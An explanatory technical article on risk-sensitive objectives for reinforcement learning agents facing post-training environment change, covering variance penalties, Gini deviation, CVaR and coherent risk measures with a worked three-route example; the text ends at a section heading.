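# Risk objectives for reinforcement learning agents whose environment changes after training

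## Agents, returns and the ways an environment can change after training

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Designers normally aim for the highest average total. This aim has two weaknesses. An agent with a high average can still crash in one episode out of twenty, and the environment where people use it may differ from the simulator or test track where it learned. Risk objectives replace or supplement the average with a more cautious measure. They define risk in different ways, so a change of environment can make one objective ineffective without affecting another.

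### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small environments of this kind on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves left, right, up or down, and receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for entering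 the goal cell.

A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state it gives the probability of each action. Over one episode the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on add up to the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1, which suits short tasks with a definite end, rewards at all steps count equally. State transitions are random, and the policy may also choose actions at random, so the same policy yields different returns in different episodes, and choosing a policy means choosing a distribution of returns.

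A risk-neutral agent ranks these distributions only by their average, J(π) = E[G]. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this classic objective with ones that include a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution into a single number and takes some account of its bad end. One of their examples is traffic control, where an engineer may want 99% confidence that a delay stays under an hour, a requirement that an average cannot express. Prashanth and Fu minimise costs, as much of the control literature does. Reversing the sign turns a cost into a reward, so the bad end of the distribution becomes the low end.

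### Occupancy

One can also describe a policy by where it takes the agent. The occupancy of a state and action is the share of discounted time that the policy spends there, averaged over episodes:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Anyone who knows the occupancy and the rewards can compute the average return. Step t contributes γᵗ times the reward of each state and action, weighted by the probability that the agent is there at that step. Collecting all the terms that belong to the same state and action gives

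J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) = [1 / (1 − γ)] Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) uses the unnormalised occupancy λ(s, a), which lacks the factor 1 − γ, so the average return is the sum of λ(s, a) r(s, a). The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues normalises the occupancy but omits 1/(1 − γ) from the return. This error doesn't change the ranking of policies, but at γ = 0.99 it makes every total 100 times too small, which matters when a total is compared with a fixed limit.

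A designer can also choose an occupancy first and compute the policy from it, because dividing λ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s. However, an occupancy does not show how the time is distributed across episodes. An agent that spends a 0.2 share of its time on dangerous ground might spend two steps out of ten there in every episode, or all ten steps in one episode out of five.

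### Chance and ignorance

An agent's returns vary because it does not fully know its environment and because the environment is itself random. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates both reasons with an automated taxi service that tries to keep journeys short. In the morning the system does not know the day's traffic, but it learns which roads are busy as it drives. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings still delay it at random, however much it learns. The direct route through the city centre has the best average time, but it occasionally takes extremely long, when bad traffic and a run of red lights coincide.

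The lights are a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is Rigter and colleagues' term for chance within a known environment. The traffic is a source of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which environment one is in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, calls these "internal" and "parametric" uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty produces a spread of returns within one MDP, while epistemic uncertainty produces a spread of average returns across the MDPs that might be the true one.

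For a long time, separate lines of work dealt with ignorance about the environment and chance within it. According to *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), robust MDPs address ignorance by planning against a set of environments, and risk-sensitive MDPs address chance by replacing the average with a risk measure. Rigter and colleagues address both with a single measure. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure to the posterior, the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible environments after seeing some data.

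Data reduce an agent's ignorance about its deployment environment only if they come from that environment. An agent can know its training environment perfectly and still meet a different one at deployment, and a probability distribution over environments covers only those its designers thought to include. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the normal case. Its agents practise in a range of source environments and then enter a target environment that generally lies outside that range. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent practises with pole lengths between 0.4 and 0.8 and then faces lengths up to 2.5.

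### What can change after training

Researchers have used the phrase "distributional shift" for many different things, among them a new layout, a policy that strays from its training data, and a world that drifts while the agent is at work. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort these out by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

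p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation, what the agent's sensors report about the state. Each factor can change on its own. The start states change when episodes begin from a different position or in a differently arranged scene. The observations change when the same state looks different, for instance because someone has moved the camera. The dynamics change when the same action in the same state leads to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities, as when friction or mass differs from its value in the simulator. The rewards change when the same transition gives a different reward. The last factor, policy implementation, changes when engineers compress a trained policy to lower numerical precision and so alter its choices.

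This list omits shifts in occupancy and in the distribution of returns because Wibowo and colleagues treat both as effects of a change in one of the factors. They separate what changes from when it changes, which can be between training and deployment, during use, or both. They count only a new rule as a change. If obstacles moved one cell per step throughout training and continue to do so afterwards, there is no shift, even though the board looks different at every step.

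An experiment tested whether these distinctions matter, using three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on a 30-by-30 board of cells with ten obstacles. One factor changed after episode 250 of 400, and the agents kept learning afterwards. A score between 0 and 1 combines success around and after the change with the speed of recovery.

| Part that changes | Before | After | DQN | A2C | PPO |
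|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start states | agent starts on the bottom side | starts on the right side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observations | accurate local view | view displaced by one cell along both axes | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | full precision | rounded values | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | obstacles stand still | obstacles move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
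| Rewards | −0.0001 per move, −10 obstacle, +10 target | −0.1, −1, +1 | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Each condition had only five runs, and several of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. But DQN and PPO differ greatly under moving obstacles, which is the change that DQN handles best and that hurts PPO most.

Results are similar for policies that stop learning before deployment. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a benchmark with over 60 base tasks and a choice of disturbances to add to them. Wibowo and colleagues cite its results for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The return is 5,751 without disturbances, 901 with random noise in the observations, and 3,790 with noise of the same numerical size in the actions, which the taxonomy counts as a change of dynamics. Noise of the same numerical size may not be equally severe in observations and actions, so the comparison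 does not prove that observation noise is more harmful in general. It does support Wibowo and colleagues' advice that any claim of robustness should name the change tested.

A new hazard falls under one of the existing factors. Wibowo and colleagues assign a hazard relocated before the episode begins to the start states, and one that starts to move during the episode to the dynamics. For a designer choosing a risk objective, a new hazard still deserves a separate name, because it makes a place that was safe in training dangerous, and returns from training don't reflect the danger. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues allow for new hazards in their set-up, where a hidden variable determines both the dynamics of each environment and which of its states are unsafe.

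In a small grid world designed by Leike and colleagues, an agent learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. They attribute the failure of ordinary agents to the objective, because algorithms that maximise return without regard to risk produce policies that may break under slight changes. They suggest that the agent could either sense the lava and steer around it or learn a cautious route that keeps as far as possible from the lava in the training world. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a harsher test, placing new obstacles across the path that was best in training.

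Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the lava world to text and tested four language models from 2025 on it. Their average rewards ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, while about 40 is attainable. The models had not been trained on the original board, and the prompts withheld both the goal and the rewards. In one failure that Çağatan and Zhao examined, the model misjudged its position relative to the gap in the lava. The scores therefore reflect the models' ability to read a map more than any habit carried over from an earlier environment.

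### Three routes

The objectives can all be compared on one small example. An agent can reach its goal by three routes, each ten steps long, and returns are undiscounted. Route A crosses a ledge for two steps. The agent falls with probability 0.05, for a return of −30, and otherwise gets a return of 10. A fall does not end the episode. Route B returns 12 or 2 with equal probability. Route C spends four steps in a corridor and always returns 6. The agent chooses a route in training and keeps to it at deployment, by which time the environment may have changed in one of two ways. Either the ledge has crumbled, which raises the probability of a fall on A from 0.05 to 0.30, or the corridor has flooded, so that C always returns −14.

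| Route | Returns in training | Average in training | Average with crumbled ledge | Average with flooded corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ledge, 2 steps) | 10 (95%) or −30 (5%) | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| B | 12 (50%) or 2 (50%) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C (corridor, 4 steps) | 6 | 6 | 6 | −14 |

A risk-neutral agent takes A because its average return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. If the probability of a fall is p, A's average return is 10 − 40p, so B is better than A once p exceeds 7.5%, and C is better than A once p exceeds 10%. If p rises to 30% and the agent still takes A, it loses 2 per episode on average, while B would still return 7. The flood does not affect A, but it ruins C, the only route whose return never varied in training.

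The ledge involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether the agent falls today is a matter of chance, but experience can reduce its ignorance about whether the ledge is sound, with a 5% risk of falling per crossing, or crumbled, with a 30% risk. Suppose the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Ten crossings without a fall have a probability of about 0.60 on the sound ledge and 0.03 on the crumbled one, so they move the odds to about 21 to 1 in favour of the sound ledge. The estimated risk of the next crossing drops from 17.5% to about 6%. Further experience cannot reduce it below 5%, because that risk remains even if the ledge is sound.

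Without discounting, occupancy is the share of steps spent in each place, which is 0.2 on the ledge for A and 0.4 in the corridor for C. Because a fall does not end the episode, the ledge share stays at 0.2 when the ledge crumbles. If the loss is counted where the fall happens, the average reward per step on the ledge decreases by 5, and over two steps this accounts for the whole drop from 8 to −2. In the taxonomy, the crumbled ledge is a change of dynamics. The flood is a change of start states if the description of a state includes the water, but a change of rewards if a state records only the agent's position.

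The numbers are meant to show how the objectives differ. They don't come from an experiment and don't support any conclusions about how real agents behave.

### Where each approach locates the risk

Penalising variance treats risk as the spread of the return around its average, so unusually high returns count as well as low ones. Conditional value-at-risk scores a policy only by the average of its worst returns. Robust planning places the risk in the environment and scores a policy by its average return in the worst of a set of possible environments. Occupancy limits define risk by the share of time the agent spends in certain states, such as the "danger" sets of Zhang, Bedi and colleagues. Expert matching defines risk as departure from demonstrated behaviour, usually measured by the gap between the agent's occupancy and the expert's.

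## Penalising the variance of the return

A variance penalty keeps the average return in the objective and subtracts a charge for spread:

J_λ(π) = E[G] − λ Var[G], where Var[G] = E[(G − E[G])²]

The variance is the average squared difference between an episode's return and the policy's average return. The objective subtracts the variance, multiplied by a weight λ, from the average return. At λ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral, and at higher values it gives up more average return for a more predictable result. Some designers instead maximise the average return subject to a limit on the variance, and λ is then the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint.

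### From portfolios to decision processes

The objective comes from finance. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed judging a portfolio by the mean and variance of its return, and choosing one for which no other portfolio has a higher mean without a higher variance, or a lower variance without a lower mean. A common way to find such portfolios is to maximise the mean minus λ times the variance, as Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) explain in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*.

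An agent's return is a sum of rewards that depend on one another, so its variance is harder to compute than its average. Sobel derived a formula for it in 1982, which Prashanth and Fu present in a form that suits learning. Let V(s) be the average return from state s and U(s) the average squared return. If r is the next reward and G′ the return after it, then G = r + γG′, and squaring gives G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′². Averaging both sides over actions and next states s′ gives

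U(s) = E[r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²U(s′)]

and the variance is U(s) − V(s)². For a fixed policy, an agent can learn U from experience step by step, just as it learns V.

Choosing a policy is harder. Planning for the average return can work backwards from the end of the episode, because a better choice at a late state never makes an earlier state worse. Sobel showed that variance lacks this property, called monotonicity. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent either a certain 10 or a choice between a certain 0 and a second fair coin flip for 0 or 10. At the choice, the certain 0 has no variance and the flip has a variance of 25. But over the whole episode, taking the certain 0 gives a variance of 25, because the return is 10 or 0 equally often, while taking the flip gives a variance of 18.75, because the return is 10 three times out of four.

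At λ = 0.3, the plan that includes the flip scores 7.5 − 0.3 × 18.75 ≈ 1.9 at the start, and the plan with the certain 0 scores −2.5. But once the agent reaches the choice, the flip scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 and the certain 0 scores 0, so the agent would refuse the flip it had planned to take. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, give the lack of monotonicity as the main reason optimising mean and variance together is computationally hard in general.

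Some algorithms restore step-by-step planning by changing what they optimise. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) starts from the mean-variance objective, which penalises the variance of the whole return once, but its update subtracts a clipped estimate of the spread at every step. The clipping ensures that the updates have a single fixed point.

### The case for a variance penalty

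The objective has one setting, λ, and its two terms, the mean and variance of the return, are familiar from comparing investments. A designer can estimate both from a list of returns, and every episode contributes to the estimates, including those with high returns.

Variance can also sometimes replace more complex risk measures. If returns are normally distributed, their mean and variance determine the probability of every bad outcome. Granados and Pacheco (2026) note in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* that the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], which is cautious for negative β, is approximately E[G] + (β/2) Var[G] when β is close to zero. A small variance penalty therefore ranks policies in nearly the same order without the exponentials, which can overflow during training.

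In the three-route example, the variance of A is 0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 38² = 76, of which the rare fall accounts for 72.2. B has a variance of 25, and C has none. The scores are 8 − 76λ for A, 7 − 25λ for B and 6 for C.

| λ | A (ledge) | B | C (corridor) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 0.01 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6 | A |
| 0.03 | 5.72 | 6.25 | 6 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.50 | 6 | C |

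The agent switches from A to B at λ = 1/51, or about 0.02, and from B to C at λ = 1/25 = 0.04. Each route is best for some value of λ, so the setting lets the designer trade average return against spread.

Two practical difficulties weaken this case. In 20 trial runs of Route A, the agent has a 36% chance of never falling, which would make the estimated variance zero. The appropriate value of λ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies averages by ten and variances by a hundred, so at λ = 0.01 the agent would switch from A to C although the routes have not changed.

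### Variance of the return and variance of the rewards

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, proposed measuring spread one step at a time. Their reward volatility is the variance of single rewards, weighted by the policy's occupancy:

ν² = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) (r(s, a) − r̄)², where r̄ = (1 − γ) E[G] is the average reward per step

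The volatility measure was designed for trading, where a bank monitors its profit every day, so low variance in the yearly total is not enough. In one example, two policies in a deterministic task both return 0 in total, but the rewards of the second swing ten times as widely as those of the first. The return variance is zero for both, while the volatility is 1/γ for the first and 100/γ for the second. If the second policy had even a slightly higher return, a mean-variance agent would choose it at any λ.

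The two variances are linked by the bound

Var[G] ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)²

The scaled return (1 − γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards in an episode, and the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. Averaging over episodes and subtracting r̄² from both sides gives the bound. Low volatility therefore guarantees low return variance, but not the reverse. In Route C, the return is 6 in every episode whether the corridor gives a reward of 0.6 at each of its ten steps or the whole 6 at the last step, but the volatility is 0 in the first case and 3.24 in the second.

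The per-step form makes learning easier. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise r̄ − λν², where the obstacle is that the penalty on each reward depends on r̄, which changes with the policy. They introduce an extra number y to take the place of r̄ and alternate between two steps:

1. Set y to the average reward per step of the current policy.
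2. Hold y fixed and train a new policy, by any risk-neutral method, on the modified reward r − λr² + 2λry.

The modified reward equals r − λ(r − y)² plus a constant, which penalises the agent for any step whose reward r is far above or below the current average y. If each round solves its second step exactly, the objective never gets worse from one round to the next. The method does not guarantee the best policy overall, but it lets designers reuse existing algorithms.

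Zhang, Liu and Whiteson combined the method with TD3, a standard risk-neutral algorithm for continuous control, and compared the combination with plain TD3 on eight simulated robot tasks. They added random noise to every action, trained for a million steps with λ = 1, and then measured the returns of 100 more episodes. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Task | Change in average return | Change in return variance |
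|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 0% | 0% |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | +1% | −41% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% |

On Hopper the agent became far more consistent with almost no loss of average return. On the last three tasks it lost about half its average return. The same λ = 1 produces different amounts of caution in different tasks, as the sensitivity to units would suggest. The experiment also included methods that penalise the variance of the whole return directly, but their learning curves stayed flat on every task, except for one method on Reacher. The per-step form is thus a useful proxy, at least with neural networks.

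Luo, Liu and colleagues show that reward volatility can be a poor proxy for return variance. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can reach the goal by a short path through a square with a random reward or by a slightly longer path with no random rewards. The longer path has zero return variance whatever the goal reward. But its reward volatility is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36.4 when it is 20, because the goal reward is so different from the others. The modified reward has the same problem. With λ = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 + 4y, where y is the average reward per step, and this is negative when y is below 5. An agent that has not yet found the goal has an average near −1, so the modified reward discourages it from going there. In the experiment, mean-variance policy iteration found the longer path when the goal reward was 20 but not when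 it was 40.

### Good surprises

At λ = 0.3, the agent in the coin example prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10. The flip can never leave it worse off than the certain 0, so no sensible form of caution justifies this choice. The agent makes it because the variance penalises the 10 for being above the average of 5 as much as it penalises the 0 for being below it.

Suppose an episode with probability p has a return x, and the agent could add a small amount δ to it. The average rises by pδ, and the variance changes by about 2pδ(x − E[G]). The addition improves the score only if x < E[G] + 1/(2λ). Above that threshold, the agent scores higher by discarding reward. Baier and colleagues report that, in tasks where rewards accumulate without a fixed limit, an optimal policy must minimise any further reward once the total exceeds a certain bound.

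The problem is mild if λ is small compared with the range of returns. At λ = 0.03, where the agent takes Route B, the cut-off is 16.7 above the average return, and B's better outcome is only 5 above the average. A designer who knows the range of returns can check this in advance. But in an open-ended task, a long run of good luck can raise the return above any cut-off.

### One-sided and linear penalties

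Markowitz wrote that "semi-variance seems a more plausible measure of risk than variance", as quoted in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020). Semi-variance averages the squared distances of returns below the mean, counting zero for each return above it. The coin flip has a semi-variance of 12.5 and scores 5 − 0.3 × 12.5 = 1.25, which beats the certain return of 0.

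Using the semi-variance only partly fixes the problem. If the prize rises from 10 to 12, the average rises to 6 and the semi-variance to 18, so the score drops to 0.6. The semi-variance grows because the unchanged outcome of 0 is now further below the average. Baier and colleagues prove that for every λ > 0 there are tasks in which every optimal policy avoids further reward after a good run.

Semi-deviation is the square root of semi-variance. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) uses it with weights between 0 and 1, where an option that is at least as good in every case never scores lower. Taking the root also partly solves the problem with units, because doubling all rewards doubles both the mean and the semi-deviation. In finance, *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) draws the same distinction between squared and unsquared measures. An investor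 who only minimises risk gets the same portfolio from either measure, but the portfolios differ when the objective also includes the mean.

Another option is to penalise the mean absolute deviation, E|G − E[G]|, which doesn't square deviations and so grows only in proportion to the distance from the average. Baier and colleagues show that with λ ≤ 1/2 some optimal policy always continues to maximise reward after a good run, and that this limit cannot be raised. They also study penalties for returns below a fixed threshold, which remove the perverse incentive because the threshold doesn't move when good outcomes improve.

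Luo, Liu and colleagues propose the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between the returns of two independent episodes:

D[G] = ½ E|G₁ − G₂|

Replacing the distance with its square would give the variance. Their paper states that the variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but this inequality holds for the standard deviation, not the variance. For example, a fair gamble between 0 and 1 has a variance and a Gini deviation of 0.25 each. One can also write D[G] as a sum over returns sorted from worst to best. In E[G] − λD[G], the weight on each return falls steadily from 1 + λ for the worst to 1 − λ for the best. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so a better outcome never lowers the score.

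Penalising Gini deviation instead of variance mainly helps during training. The gradient of the variance contains the squared return, so a large reward makes the updates erratic. When Luo, Liu and colleagues raised the goal reward in the maze from 20 to 40, all three methods that penalise return variance did worse, although the safe path was as safe as before. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander received 100 for landing, plus large random noise averaging zero if it landed on the right half of the ground. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The Gini agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed more often on the left, where there was no added noise. The Gini method needs a batch of episodes for each update, 30 in the lander test, which makes it slower than methods that learn at every step.

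*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to nine measures. The variance-based measures again produced unstable updates. Gini deviation and CVaR deviation (the gap between the average return and the average of the worst returns) performed consistently across tasks. Mean absolute deviation and semi-deviation were competitive.

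Stable training does not imply protection against rare disasters, however, as the three routes show.

| Measure of spread | A | B | C | Choice as λ rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 76 | 25 | 0 | A, then B from 0.020, then C from 0.040 |
| Semi-variance | 72.2 | 12.5 | 0 | A, then B from 0.017, then C from 0.080 |
| Semi-deviation | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0 | A, then B from 0.20, then C from 0.28 |
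| Mean absolute deviation | 3.8 | 5 | 0 | A, then C from 0.53 |
| Gini deviation | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0 | A, then C from 1.05 |

Without squaring, the rare fall on A counts for less than the frequent small variation on B. The agent stays on the ledge throughout the safe range of λ, where the penalty avoids perverse choices. This range extends up to 1/2 for the mean absolute deviation and up to 1 for the Gini deviation. Squaring causes the trouble with units and good surprises, but it also gives heavy weight to a return 38 below the average, even if it occurs only once in twenty episodes. Semi-deviation keeps some of this emphasis and ignores good surprises, and it is the only replacement in the table that selects B for some λ within its safe range.

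### Hazards without spread

After the flood, Route C returns −14 in every episode, so its variance stays at zero. The average return reflects the damage, but the variance penalty is zero. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *TRAM* against methods that reuse trained policies and select among them by return variance. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, every policy's return has zero variance, and the selection becomes risk-neutral even when every episode crosses a hazard.

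None of the replacements solves this problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues define a measure of variability as zero for any guaranteed outcome and unchanged when the same amount is added to every outcome. All nine of their measures meet this definition, so each assigns zero risk to a guaranteed return of −14. Reward volatility is above zero for a deterministic hazard only if crossing the hazard makes the rewards uneven. If each of the ten steps through the flooded corridor gives a reward of −1.4, the volatility is also zero.

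Variance also doesn't measure where the agent goes. Chehade and colleagues point out that a path with low variance can cross a dangerous region, while a safer path can have higher variance because of harmless randomness. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) gives an example in which variance is lower where the danger is greater. A gambler bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin and must stop when the money runs out. Over three bets, a gambler who starts with one dollar goes bankrupt with probability 62.5%, and the variance of the final amount is 2. A gambler who starts with four dollars cannot go bankrupt in that time, yet the variance is 3. The poorer gambler's variance is lower because bankruptcy ends the betting, which limits the spread of final amounts.

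If the reward penalised entering a hazard heavily enough, maximising the average return would already make the agent avoid it. The designer can do this for hazards they can identify and set a penalty for before training. But the agent would avoid those hazards even at λ = 0, so blaming the reward does not defend the variance penalty.

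## Weighing the worst outcomes with conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average of the worst α share of returns. With α = 0.1 and a thousand episodes, it is the average of the hundred lowest returns. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. CVaR is in the same units as the reward. The flooded corridor returns −14 every time, so its variance is zero but its CVaR is −14 at every level.

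### Value-at-risk and CVaR

CVaR grew out of value-at-risk, which banks use to report how much they might lose. For returns, value-at-risk is the return at the upper edge of the worst α share:

VaR_α(G) = the smallest x for which Pr(G ≤ x) ≥ α

CVaR averages value-at-risk over all levels up to α:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du

On Route A, falls happen in 5% of episodes, so at α = 0.1 they make up half of the worst tenth. The other half are ordinary crossings that return 10. The CVaR is therefore (−30 + 10)/2 = −10, while the value-at-risk is 10.

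| Route | Average | Value-at-risk, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ledge) | 8 | 10 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| C (corridor) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises CVaR takes Route C, while one that maximises value-at-risk takes the ledge. If a fall returned −3,000, the ledge's CVaR would drop to −1,495, but its value-at-risk would still be 10, so the second agent would still take it. Value-at-risk depends on how often returns fall below a threshold, not on how far below they fall, so a disaster with a probability under α does not lower it.

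Papers on CVaR use different conventions, and the same symbol can mean opposite things, even within one paper. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) uses costs and calls the measure expected shortfall. In its definition, α is a confidence level, but in its formula for optimising the measure, α is the share of worst outcomes to average. At α = 0.95, the definition averages the worst 5% of costs and the formula averages the worst 95%.

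### The threshold formula

The definition requires sorting the returns, which is awkward for an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Rockafellar and Uryasev found an equivalent form in 2000 that avoids this. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give it for returns:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − G)⁺] }

Here b is a threshold, and (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return G falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b by one unit adds 1 through the first term and subtracts Pr(G < b)/α through the second. This increases the total as long as less than a share α of returns lies below b, so the best threshold is the value-at-risk. For Route A at α = 0.1, a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 10 × 0.05 × 40 = −10, which is the CVaR. Thresholds of 0 and 12 give lower values, −15 and −28.

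For a fixed b, the only part of the objective that depends on the policy is an average, which existing reinforcement learning methods can optimise. Fixing the extra number y in mean-variance policy iteration likewise turns the reward volatility problem into optimising an average. Han and colleagues extend the idea to a wide class of measures that can be written as an optimisation over a single extra number. Variance belongs to this class because it is the smallest value of E[(G − v)²] over all v. Han and colleagues train policies for the whole class with one actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy together with an estimate of its value, and test it on simulated arbitrage trading.

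### Four axioms for a measure of risk

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties that any sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For returns, with ρ(X) as the score of an uncertain return X, the axioms are:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if X ≥ Y in every case, ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) | a return that is never worse never scores lower |
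| Translation | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | a guaranteed bonus raises the score by its own amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0 | doubling all returns doubles the score |
| Superadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | combining two risks never makes them worse in total |

Monotonicity rules out preferring a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10, as the mean-variance agent did. Translation lets a financial regulator read a negative score as the amount of capital that a bank must add to make its position acceptable. Positive homogeneity removes the variance penalty's dependence on units.

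Superadditivity expresses the idea that diversification reduces risk. Without it, a bank could reduce the capital it needs on paper by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Value-at-risk has the first three properties but lacks this one. Suppose three agents each take Route A once, independently, and the designer adds up their returns. At α = 0.1, each agent has a value-at-risk of 10, for a total of 30. But the probability of at least one fall is 14.3%, which is more than α, so the value-at-risk of the summed return is −10. CVaR satisfies superadditivity in this example. The three separate CVaRs add up to −30, while the CVaR of the summed return is higher, at about −13, because three falls together are very unlikely.

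CVaR satisfies all four axioms at every level α. This is a strong argument for choosing it over variance or value-at-risk, though some of the axioms are more compelling than others. Few people would give up monotonicity. Positive homogeneity implies that a loss twice as large is only twice as bad, which is false for a company that can survive a loss of 30 but not one of 60. Superadditivity matters more to a designer who runs many agents or adds up several sources of reward than to one who runs a single agent with one return. Some theorists therefore replace positive homogeneity and superadditivity with a weaker condition, that a blend of two risks scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores.

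### Entropic and spectral measures

The entropic risk measure, which a small variance penalty approximates, satisfies the weaker condition. With β > 0 as the degree of caution, it is

ρ_β(G) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

The exponential gives very low returns a very large weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of return.

At β = 0.1 the entropic values of the three routes are about −3.0, 5.8 and 6, so the agent again takes Route C. The mean-variance approximation, E[G] − (β/2) Var[G], is good for Route B, at 5.75, but for Route A it gives 4.2, far above the true value, because a rare and large loss makes the omitted terms important. The agent takes A for β below about 0.025, B up to about 0.08, and C beyond that. The units of reward matter, as they do for the variance penalty, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by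 ten.

Entropic value-at-risk restores coherence by taking the largest value of ρ_β(G) − (1/β) log(1/α) over all β > 0. It is never higher than CVaR at the same α. For Route A at α = 0.1, it is about −25, compared with a CVaR of −10.

Spectral risk measures also generalise CVaR. They take a weighted average of all returns, in which a better return never gets more weight than a worse one. CVaR is the case that gives the worst α share of returns a weight of 1/α and the rest a weight of zero. The mean minus λ times the Gini deviation is another spectral measure when λ is at most 1.

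For α between 0.05 and 1, Route A has a CVaR of 10 − 2/α, which exceeds Route C's 6 once α is above 0.5. The agent therefore takes C when α is below 0.5 and A when it is above, and never takes B. CVaR never penalises good luck, but for any α up to 0.5 it gives B's better outcome zero weight, so B is worth 2 to the agent and would still be worth 2 if that outcome were a million.

A mixture of the average and CVaR, ωE[G] + (1 − ω)CVaR_α(G), is also a spectral measure and gives some weight to good outcomes. At α = 0.1, the agent chooses B when ω is between 0.80 and about 0.92.

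### Learning from the worst episodes

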